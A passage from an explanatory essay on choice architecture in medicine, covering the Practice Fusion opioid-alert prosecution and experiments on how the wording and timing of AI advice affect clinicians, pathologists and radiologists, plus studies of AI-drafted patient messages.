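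In *Last but not Least*, Haque and Ginsparg (2010) checked whether geography explained the advantage of first place by comparing papers from the same region. Among European theory papers, those in first place by accident had a median of 12 citations, and those in the middle had 8. Among North American theory papers, the medians were 12 and 11, so the advantage nearly disappeared, but in phenomenology they were 14 and 8. Geography doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, although the NBER study is more convincing because the researchers whose papers it tracked had no deadline to aim for.

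The follow-up also found an advantage at the end of the list. Phenomenology papers that came last but were not submitted close to the deadline had a median of 12 citations, twice the median for those in the middle. Some readers used a page that showed the papers in reverse order, but more than 80% of web readers in these fields did not. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that other readers skim the middle of the list and concentrate again near the end.

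A physicist who reads the first paper on a list instead of an equally good one further down has not made the kind of mistake a fingerprint examiner makes by missing a match. The order mainly harms researchers whose papers are lower on the list, since universities use citation counts when deciding whom to promote. In September 2015 the NBER began randomizing the order of papers separately for each email. This gives every paper the same chance of being first, though it doesn't make anyone read more carefully.

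Some arXiv users proposed the same change. Others objected that it would do readers a disservice, because authors who rush to be first tend to have important papers. The citation figures support this objection, although about a tenth of the astrophysics papers that reached first place this way had at most one citation years later. Haque and Ginsparg preferred to let readers sort the list by their own interests.

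## A criminal case over prescribing alerts paid for by an opioid maker

A drug company can have millions of dollars at stake in what physicians choose from a menu. In January 2020 Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that sold no drugs, admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer to build an alert meant to increase prescriptions of the manufacturer's products.

Practice Fusion gave its EHR software to independent doctors for free and paid for it with advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reports that roughly 30,000 practices used the software. The company also charged drug makers for alerts that appeared while a doctor was seeing a patient.

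Most of what is known about the case comes from two court documents filed by the Department of Justice. Practice Fusion accepted the *Statement of Facts* (2020) as true. The *Information* (2020), which sets out the criminal charges, is more detailed, but the company did not admit everything in it. Both call the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X". Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, identify it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

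### The deal

When Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013, they considered screening patients for their suitability for long-term opioid treatment, including any history of substance abuse, but dropped the idea. By 2015 Purdue was concerned that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered an alert that would help sell extended-release opioids, which enter the bloodstream over many hours. Its targets included patients who had never taken an opioid and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for Purdue.

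Practice Fusion calculated that the alert would gain Purdue 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue, or 5.8 to 7.8 times its cost. The employee in charge of the account told colleagues to leave these figures out of the written proposal and explain them in person. According to the charges, Purdue's marketers estimated a lower return of 2 to 1, which they later reduced to 1.31 to 1.

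The contract took effect in March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, which, according to the charges, came in equal parts from the marketing budgets of its three extended-release brands. Under the contract, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product.

### What the physician saw

The finished product consisted of three alerts:

1. The first encouraged the physician to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
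2. The second appeared if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in the previous three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. It suggested the Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire about how bad the pain was now, on average, at its worst and at its least, and how it affected the patient.
3. The third appeared if the patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire. It called for a follow-up plan.

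The physician filled in the plan by choosing from a drop-down menu of ten options in alphabetical order. The options included biofeedback, physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist. The seventh was "Opioid Therapy", with short-acting and long-acting or extended-release opioids listed in brackets.

This menu was fairly mild choice architecture. It had no default, and it put all opioids on one line while giving other treatments several. In Tannenbaum's vignettes, that arrangement reduced the choice of aggressive drugs. The earlier steps probably mattered more. They led a physician who might have spent the visit on a patient's blood pressure to measure pain, measure it again in more detail, and then record what she would do about it. According to the charges, Purdue expected repeated assessment to increase prescriptions, and one of its own physicians noted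 a concern that the questionnaire could increase the use of extended-release opioids.

### Who designed it

Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert. Purdue's director of electronic marketing and Practice Fusion's account manager, neither a physician, then proposed changes to make prescriptions more likely. In January 2016 Purdue's director asked for a box that physicians could tick to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping this would prompt them to reconsider the patient's treatment. The account manager soon sent back a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing them, approved the draft.

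Purdue later asked for a menu of the treatments in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, plus opioids. Prosecutors also alleged that the marketing director chose the pain questionnaire with his team, helped define chronic pain for the alert, and had to approve the logic that triggered it. In a list of concerns, the Purdue physician warned that the program "can't look as if we are directing information or therapy".

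### Where it departed from medical standards

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its guideline on opioids for chronic pain while the companies were designing the alert, and staff at both companies read it. The CDC advised doctors to prefer other treatments and, if they did prescribe an opioid, to start with an immediate-release one. It advised considering extended-release opioids only for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. The drug's approved label also limited its use to severe pain that other treatments could not control.

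Practice Fusion's menu applied none of these conditions. It offered extended-release opioids for patients who had never taken an opioid, whose pain was only a 4, or who had come in with two separate short-term complaints within a few months. The journal article warned that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain. It also listed extended-release drugs among the risk factors for overdose and recommended ways to screen patients for misuse, which the companies left out.

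The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* that the government discounted the research the companies had cited. The menu put extended-release opioids on an equal footing with treatments that doctors are supposed to try first, and the people who asked for the opioids to be listed wanted to sell more of them. The companies have a partial defense, since opioids suit some patients with chronic pain and a list of possible treatments is not a recommendation to use each of them.

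### Scale and settlement

The alerts ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. In less than five months, they had reached 97,000 healthcare providers during visits by 7.5 million patients. At a meeting in December 2016, a Purdue lawyer objected that the program had not had a proper legal review and considered pausing it. Practice Fusion then supplied documents for a review but did not explain the program's commercial purpose in them, and the alerts stayed on for more than two years.

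Under the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), prosecutors filed two criminal charges but agreed to drop them after three years if the company kept to the terms. Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25,398,300 |
| Forfeiture of Purdue's payment | $959,700 |
| Civil settlement | $118,642,000 |

The civil settlement also covered claims that Practice Fusion had made similar deals over thirteen other alerts and had misled the body that certified its software. The civil claims remain allegations, except for conduct admitted in the criminal case, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that Allscripts, which had since bought Practice Fusion, said the conduct predated the purchase.

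### Did prescribing change?

Practice Fusion told Purdue in December 2016 that there had been "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alerts began. It also admitted in the settlement that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Neither fact proves that the alerts changed prescribing. The alerts responded to pain scores, so doctors who saw more patients in pain would have received more alerts and probably prescribed more opioids anyway.

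Prosecutors also alleged that the alerts led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. The company did not admit this, and the agreement required it to do so only if it broke the terms and failed to fix the breach. Even 50,000 extra prescriptions would be only one for every 4,600 alerts, so the program could have done serious harm although almost none of the alerts changed a prescription.

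Other figures are easy to misread. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Without Oversight, Electronic Prescribing Can Harm Patients* reports that more than 140,000 patients were prescribed opioids following an alert, but some of them would have received opioids without one. The two companies presented a poster at a public symposium showing that the share of care plans with opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But the alerts also led doctors to write thousands more care plans each month, and if the total grew by more than 64%, the number with opioids rose even though the share fell. The poster did not report actual prescriptions.

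The court papers contain no controlled comparison, but Li and Zhou made one using Medicare records. They compared 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the scheme began with physicians of the same specialties in the same areas who used other software. In a difference-in-differences analysis, Practice Fusion's users had 5.9% more claims for long-acting opioids from 2016 to 2018 than they would otherwise have had, or about 0.8 more per physician each year. Claims for short-acting opioids did not change significantly.

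That comes to about 4,300 extra claims a year among these physicians' Medicare patients alone, so the prosecutors' estimate for all of Practice Fusion's users seems plausible. Long-acting opioid claims fell in both groups, from 16.2 to 13.7 a year among Practice Fusion's users and from 17.5 to 13.9 among the others, so the alerts apparently slowed a decline.

After Practice Fusion removed the alerts, the difference grew to 11.6%. Li and Zhou attribute this to habits the physicians had formed. By contrast, doctors stopped ordering the platelet test described earlier as soon as the default disappeared. The difference in opioid prescribing may also have persisted because treatment can continue for years, so patients who started in 2017 may still have been getting prescriptions in 2020. But the difference also appeared among physicians who had moved to another city and presumably had mostly new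 patients, although that estimate was much less precise.

The comparison still assumes that prescribing in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the alerts. Doctors who choose free software may differ from their neighbours, and may have been slower to give up long-acting opioids anyway. The researchers had only three earlier years of data to check this assumption. Their results remain statistically significant if the trends later diverged by up to three-quarters of the largest year-to-year divergence in those years, but not at the usual 5% level if they diverged by the full amount. The study is good evidence that the alerts increased prescribing, though weaker than a randomized trial would be.

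### What only a prosecution could show

No ethics committee would approve a trial that steered patients towards a more dangerous drug to benefit its manufacturer. The opioid trials described earlier all tried to reduce prescribing, and the people who ran them had no reason to hide their purpose. In the criminal case, prosecutors could obtain the emails and contracts that established why someone had designed an alert the way they did. Prosecutors showed that a company with an interest in physicians' choices had paid to influence those choices, and that the arrangement lasted almost three years in ordinary practice.

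The case bears on the idea that physicians follow a layout because they take it as advice. A doctor using Practice Fusion's software would reasonably have assumed that a clinical alert came from people who wanted her patients to get better. She might have known from her medical training that an extended-release opioid was a poor first choice, but she could not have known from it that a marketing department had asked for the drug to be listed among the options.

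The case cannot show how common such arrangements are, because prosecutors found this one by investigating a particular company. A sponsor's interest also does not always conflict with the patient's. Practice Fusion's sales pitch cited an earlier program paid for by a vaccine manufacturer, and an alert of that kind might well benefit patients.

### Disclosure rules since the case

The agreement with prosecutors required an independent organization to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it. For other vendors, the main federal safeguard has been disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs the voluntary federal certification program for health record software, tightened its rules with a regulation called HTI-1. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that certified software already had to identify who developed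 a decision-support tool and who funded it. The new rule also required details such as the tool's intended use and the data used to develop it. A vendor could provide the information through a link instead of displaying it with the alert.

Since January 2025, vendors have had to supply 31 such details for predictive tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). In October 2026 ONC finalized another regulation, HTI-5, which removes that requirement from 28 December, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks. The agency reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care, compliance was expensive, and other federal rules covered the safety of algorithms. Most commenters opposed the change, and some argued that the descriptions mainly helped the hospital staff who buy and monitor software.

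Practice Fusion's alert applied fixed thresholds to pain scores, so it was not a predictive tool. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes the proposed cut as applying to predictive tools, which suggests that vendors may still have to disclose who paid for simpler alerts. But a funding disclosure protects a physician only if the vendor is honest and someone reads it. Li and Zhou found that the lasting effect on prescribing was smaller in states where the settlement had attracted more public attention. This suggests that knowing about a sponsor can help, although those states may have differed in other ways, and physicians are much more likely to notice a national scandal than a disclosure link.

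## Experiments on how and when clinicians are shown AI advice

Developers of honest medical software face many of the same design choices that Practice Fusion made in its sponsor's favour. Once an AI system has produced an estimate or recommendation, someone must decide how to word it and when to show it. Researchers can vary the wording or timing while keeping the system the same, which lets them separate the effect of the presentation from the effect of the advice.

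### Recommending an action or flagging a case

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to decide online whether to call for medical help or the police in mental health emergencies. Participants made decisions with and without AI advice, which came from either a biased or an unbiased system. The researchers also varied whether the advice was a prescriptive recommendation of what to do or a descriptive flag, which gave information about the case without recommending a response.

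Without advice, participants' decisions showed no bias. When the biased system made recommendations, both clinicians and non-experts chose to call the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only flagged cases, their decisions stayed unbiased.

This is a good reason to prefer flags when a system might be biased, but it doesn't show that flags are useful. The participants were unbiased to begin with, so on this measure the AI advice could only do harm, and a flag that everyone ignored would have scored well. Whether flags are better overall depends on how people respond to them when the advice could improve their decisions.

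AI output can also change what clinicians do when it only describes a patient's risk and doesn't recommend an action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents interpreted breast images alongside risk estimates, some of which were wrong. When the estimate was wrong but residents still chose the right diagnostic category, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases. The researchers describe this as giving up autonomy over the decision that matters most to the patient. A more charitable reading is that the residents treated the estimate as further information about the patient, which would have been sensible if it had been accurate.

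### One recommendation or several options

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) was a harder test of the idea that less prescriptive advice protects clinicians. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians treat the resulting drop in blood pressure with intravenous fluids, drugs called vasopressors, or both, and the right combination is often unclear. A typical hard case is a patient with a history of heart failure who has already had a lot of fluid.

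The AI system in the experiment searched hospital records for the 100 most similar cases, calculated the death rate after each of 12 treatment plans, and recommended the plan with the lowest rate. One weakness of this method is that doctors tend to withdraw treatment from recovering patients, so a low death rate after withdrawal doesn't prove that withdrawal helps. On the records of 6,928 other patients, the system's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. But its performance relative to those doctors was significantly worse when the plausible treatments differed widely or the patient had abnormal results in many organ systems.

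Sivaraman and colleagues used six such cases, all based on real patients. They recruited 228 American critical care physicians, 78% of whom rated themselves experts in treating sepsis. Each physician decided on four to six cases, choosing among 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours, and had AI advice on all but one case. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats. Five intensive care specialists who had not seen the AI output had already agreed on a rating for every plan. A decision counted as optimal if the chosen plan had the highest rating for that case.

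| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

The only significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid. The single recommendation's advantages of 9 percentage points over no advice (p = 0.077) and 8 points over the options to consider could be due to chance. The significant result is less secure than it looks, because the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.049) in the analysis Sivaraman and colleagues had planned, which compared the specialists' ratings on their full seven-point scale. They switched to the share of optimal decisions because it was easier to interpret.

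The evidence therefore does not justify concluding that a single recommendation improves decisions. But the researchers found no sign that the looser formats protected physicians from poor advice, although they had expected this because those formats leave more of the reasoning to the physician.

### Moving partway towards the advice

Physicians who saw one recommendation did far better than if they had always followed it, which would have given a success rate of 31.8%. That rate implies that the recommended plan was optimal in about two of the six cases. In the other four, physicians could succeed only by choosing a different plan.

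The researchers arranged the treatment plans on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and called two plans adjacent if they were one step apart. Physicians chose the exact plan recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice, and they copied poor recommendations about as readily as good ones. The share choosing a plan adjacent to the recommended one fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, although the rise on its own was not significant.

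Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation, and suggest that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the case and then move partway towards the advice. They often accepted the advice about fluids but changed the advice about vasopressors. For one patient, the share of physicians who chose to start a vasopressor only if fluids failed rose by 24 percentage points. The AI system couldn't have recommended that plan, because none of its 12 options was conditional.

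The researchers describe the adaptation as selective, as if physicians could tell good advice from poor. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that physicians tended to move about one step towards the recommendation whatever its quality. When the advice was good, nearly half would have chosen a plan adjacent to the recommended one without it, so one step took many of them to the recommended plan. When the advice was poor, most would have started further away, so one step took them only to a plan next to the recommended one.

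If that is what happened, the physicians were partly lucky. When the recommendation was poor, their odds of making an optimal decision were 48 times higher with an adjacent plan than with a more distant one (margin of error from 14 to 173), so the best plan was evidently very often next to the poor recommendation. Had the system recommended fluids for a patient who needed drugs to remove them, moving towards its advice would have made decisions worse. The experiment included only about four poor recommendations, too few to show which kind of error is more common. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result.

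There is little direct evidence that advice made physicians think harder. Of the 158 who left comments, seven suggested that it had, five of them in the single-recommendation group. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

With two or three options to consider, physicians chose a listed plan 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without advice, and the quality of the advice made no significant difference. The lists often left out the best plan, and a physician who wanted to take the advice could pick the listed plan closest to her own idea without reconsidering the case. Some physicians also found it confusing when the options conflicted. In the experiment by Altinger and colleagues, naming more drugs in an alert also made physicians more likely to accept one of them, which is useful when the listed drugs are good ones.

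When the system told physicians which options to avoid, it mostly named plans that few would have chosen anyway, so the advice could change few decisions. But it did harm when it warned against a good treatment, as the share of physicians choosing one of the plans it warned against fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Twenty-three physicians said they would rather be told what to do than what not to do.

The sepsis results contradict those of Adam and colleagues less directly than they seem to. A list of options to consider or avoid is still advice about what to do, whereas a flag describes the case. Adam's participants also could choose only medical help or the police, so they could not partly follow a recommendation. A physician choosing a dose or a combination of treatments can partly follow a recommendation she doubts. Less prescriptive wording may therefore matter most for yes-or-no decisions, where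 people must either follow a recommendation completely or reject it. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving the same clinicians flags and recommendations for both kinds of decision.

### Showing the AI output first or second

A radiologist can commit to an answer before seeing the AI output, just as some fingerprint examiners analyse a mark before seeing any candidate print. This is meant to prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, without adequate independent checking.

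Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and colleagues tested showing radiologists AI advice before or after an initial reading in a 2026 study in *European Radiology*. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI system that graded them on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers shifted the AI system's grade by one category for 30% of the mammograms without telling the radiologists. The radiologists saw the grade before deciding in half of the readings with a shifted grade, and in the other half they saw it after an initial reading and could then change their minds.

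The radiologists followed the wrong grade in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when it came first, and abandoned a correct first impression for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it came second. The difference of 2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and accounting for there being only six radiologists would widen that margin.

The two percentages also measure slightly different things. A radiologist who sees the wrong grade first and agrees with it might have made the same mistake alone, so 36.1% probably overstates the AI system's influence. When the grade comes second, it can mislead only a radiologist whose first reading was correct. If first readings were as accurate as the radiologists' unaided readings of the unaltered mammograms (86.2%), about 155 of the 180 were correct, and the radiologists reversed 39% of those. On these figures, making an initial reading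 did not visibly protect radiologists from being misled by the wrong grade.

How the AI system presented its grade may have mattered more than when it did so. In the last session, the radiologists also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that had most influenced the system. They followed the wrong grade in 17.8% of these readings when it came first and 17.2% when it came second. A heatmap could help by showing that the system had reacted to something harmless. But this session used the same mammograms as the previous one, at least a month later, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or growing doubts about the system. The size of the reduction is also uncertain, since the adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 for the AI-first readings corresponds to a fall from 36% to about 24%, rather than the observed 17.8%.

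The two least experienced radiologists followed the wrong grade in 41.7% of AI-first readings, and the two most experienced did so in 30.0%. Two people per group are too few to say much about the effect of experience, but an earlier, larger study had a similar result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested grades that were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

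That is a 60-point drop for the first group and a 37-point drop for the second. Because the comparison has no unaided readings, both drops include the help from correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. Even so, the gap between the groups is among the clearest signs that experience protects against any of the influences described so far. But the very experienced readers still misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

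### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. One group saw the AI output along with the X-ray. The other group recorded provisional answers first, then saw the output and could revise them.

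The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI output less often, whether or not it was accurate, and rarely revised their answers when it disagreed with them. They also considered it less useful. Recording provisional answers did not lengthen the task, which the researchers had not expected. For findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal, the order made very little difference, perhaps because radiologists look for these carefully anyway.

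Reading the scans before seeing the AI system's output reduced its influence on radiologists in this experiment, but it made them less responsive to good advice as well as bad. The AI system was more accurate than the radiologists, so the group that saw its output immediately should have gained from agreeing with it more. That group gained only slightly, because they also followed the system when it was wrong.

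When physicians received clinical information without AI, by contrast, the facts that came last often had the most influence. Writing down an answer may explain the difference. Once a radiologist has marked a finding as absent, that answer stands unless she changes it, so her first opinion becomes the default. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes mental effort and that people find it hard to reverse their decisions.

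Pesapane's radiologists changed their judgments much more readily than Fogliato's, perhaps because the tasks differed. They gave each mammogram one grade, and the altered grade was only one category away from the AI system's original output, so accepting it was a small concession. Fogliato's radiologists answered 33 yes-or-no questions about every image, and only about 7% of the findings were present. With so many questions to review, they had good reason to leave most of their answers unchanged. But one study had 19 participants and the other had six, so the difference could also come from the individuals who took part.

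Earlier experiments with members of the public also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which recording a prediction before seeing the AI's advice slightly improved predictions, another in which it made no detectable difference, and a third in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice.

Clinicians who change their minds after seeing AI output may be correcting an error. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's findings and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed a grade, they were about as likely to say that the system had found something they had missed as to say that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the system. Added confidence is harder to defend without a new observation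 to support it.

Experts may also be more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined a system in which two readers assess each mammogram and the second knows the first one's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI system instead of a person. Second readers may have been more sceptical of the AI system, but it also raised more false alarms than human readers did, and its mistakes may have been easier to spot. Final accuracy was lower when the AI system went first (80.8%, compared with 85.0%), so the second readers' corrections did not make up for its extra errors.

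### How much weight pathologists gave an AI estimate

Experts may move only partway towards wrong advice, which a count of how often they follow it would miss. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured these partial shifts with a task that has a numerical answer. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, which helps to determine whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. The experts assessed 20 images without help, then the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen.

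The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the other two:

estimate with AI ≈ 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

A pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would, on average, answer about 29%. Many physicians in the sepsis experiment seem to have made the same kind of compromise.

A weight of 0.44 does not by itself show bias. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best policy is to average them, which gives each a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, so the pathologists gave the AI estimates more weight than people usually give human advice.

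The true influence was probably smaller than 0.44, because the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. Suppose the right answer is 40%, the AI system says 40%, and a pathologist says 25% in the first round, partly through bad luck. Two weeks later, she would probably give a figure closer to 40% even without seeing an AI estimate. In the model, that whole change counts as the AI system's influence.

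The same problem affects the comparison of good and bad advice. The weight on the AI estimate was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first answer, and 0.30 when it was further away. Pathologists may well have recognized some of the poor estimates. But even if they hadn't, a second look at a badly wrong first answer would tend to bring it closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI estimate.

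Rosbach and colleagues counted outright errors using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, the AI system was on the wrong side of the cut-off and a pathologist moved from the correct side to join it. In 29 assessments, the AI system was right and the pathologist moved from the wrong side to the correct one. The net loss of nine correct assessments is small enough to be chance. Yet the pathologists' average error fell by 2 to 3 percentage points when they had AI estimates, so an AI system can evidently bring estimates closer to the truth on average without improving the decisions that depend on them.

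The 7% is also a share of all the assessments, including those in which the AI system was right or the pathologist was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among assessments where the pathologist was initially right and the AI estimate was wrong. But some of the 38 would presumably have crossed the cut-off on a second look even without AI.

Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown. The weight on the AI estimate was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it, which is consistent with people relying more on what is on the screen when they are short of time. Nineteen correct answers were overturned in each condition, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. A countdown on each image is a rather artificial pressure, since a busy pathologist usually has many cases and can decide which to hurry.

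More experienced pathologists relied on the AI system less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up across four bands of experience, so a pathologist with more than 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower than one with fewer than five. However, only two participants had fewer than five years' experience. Lower reliance is also an advantage only when the advice is poor. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI system relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with a machine is reassuring even when both are wrong.

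The pathologists had all formed their own view of the image two weeks earlier, but they probably didn't remember it when they looked at the image again with the AI estimate. The study therefore measures how much AI advice influences someone who sees it at once. It can't show whether the advice would have influenced the pathologists less if they had just written down their own answer.

### Does forming a view first protect experts?

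In the veterinary study, radiologists who recorded an answer before seeing the AI output agreed with it less when it was wrong. This is the best evidence that answering first protects against wrong advice. The breast imaging study, the only one of these studies to report rates for wrong advice in both orders, found a difference of 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. A large protective effect in that setting looks unlikely, but a reduction of 5 or 10 points is still possible and would matter a great deal in a screening programme that reads hundreds of thousands of images.

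However large the protection from recording a view first, it seems to come from making experts less likely to change their minds in general. Whether that helps depends on whether the expert or the AI system is right more often when they disagree. Suppose they disagree about 100 cases, and the AI system is right in 60 and the expert in the other 40. If the expert adopts the system's answer in half the cases, without being able to tell when it is right, she is right in 50. If recording her own view first makes her adopt its answer in only 30 cases, she is right in 46. If the AI system is instead right in 40 cases and the expert in 60, the same change raises the number she gets right from 50 to 54.

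A first reading is therefore most valuable where the AI system is weaker than the expert, as in the complex sepsis cases, or where nobody yet knows how good the system is. It is a disadvantage where the system is clearly better, unless the expert can tell which of the system's answers to doubt. None of these experiments shows that committing to an answer first helps experts do this.

Having experts record their judgment before they see the AI output preserves what they first thought, which is one reason Pesapane and colleagues suggest doing so. A hospital can use these records to find cases in which the expert and the AI disagreed, but it may have to send those cases to another reader itself. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who disagreed with the AI output were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion if they had answered first.

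## AI drafts and missing AI warnings as starting points for expert review

In most of those experiments, clinicians had to enter their own answer whatever the AI system suggested. In much of the software used in practice, the AI output is already there as the default answer. A program drafts a reply to a patient, and the physician sends it unless she edits it. Detection software leaves a mammogram unmarked, and the woman gets an all-clear unless the radiologist suspects a problem. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, asks permission to run a command and runs it once the user approves.

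Only the draft is a default in the strict sense. A missing AI mark doesn't change what happens if a radiologist does nothing, because recalling a woman for more tests requires the radiologist to act with or without AI software. A permission prompt is an active choice, because the agent's command doesn't run until the user answers. However, saying no interrupts the work.

### Errors that survive in a drafted reply

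Many American patients write to their doctors through online portals, and more than 100 health systems use AI to help answer them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The article describes a simulation in which Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI drafts replying to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors:

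- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts containing four errors and missed two-thirds of the errors on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and each faulty draft was sent unchanged by between 35% and 45%. Only one physician corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 15 said the drafts were safe to use, although at least 14 of them had left an error uncorrected.

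Physicians who edited a draft had not necessarily checked it for errors. For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four changed something else, possibly the tone, and left the error in place. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of review would have concluded that these physicians had reviewed the draft carefully.

The study had no group of physicians replying without drafts, so it can't show how many of the errors the drafts caused. A physician would be unlikely to make the same misspelling on her own, but she might have overlooked the ketoacidosis even without a draft. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, they would probably be even less vigilant in a real inbox where errors were rarer, but the researchers didn't test this by varying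 the number of faulty drafts.

### Most drafts go unused

In ordinary work, clinicians do not use most AI drafts. During a five-week deployment at Stanford in 2023, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available when they replied. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found that average use in live pilots was no higher than 20%, though in one pilot it rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses. Clinicians in that pilot used 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in a later New York deployment used 19.4% of drafts, and that better instructions to the AI system raised the figure from 12% to 20%.

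These numbers are compatible with Biro's because they measure different things. Clinicians chose to start from 20% of the drafts, whereas 35% to 45% of the physicians in Biro's study sent a faulty draft unedited after researchers had asked them to work on it. The Stanford software had one button to start with the draft and another to start with a blank reply, so clinicians had to choose the draft before it could become a default.

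Clinicians could also be selective about which drafts they used. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in the drafts for 1,570 messages. Clinicians had used 132 of these drafts. The checker found an average of 0.27 errors in the drafts they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The clinicians may have recognized the bad drafts, or they may have used drafts mainly for simple questions, which an AI system is less likely to get wrong. A few subtle omissions, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. But the largest of these differences was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132, so it could easily be chance.

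None of this shows how carefully clinicians read the drafts they use. A physician who ignores four drafts out of five may still miss most of the errors in the one she uses. The drafts she ignores may also influence her, because the software displays them before she decides how to reply. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, wrote longer replies, and took no less time to write them.

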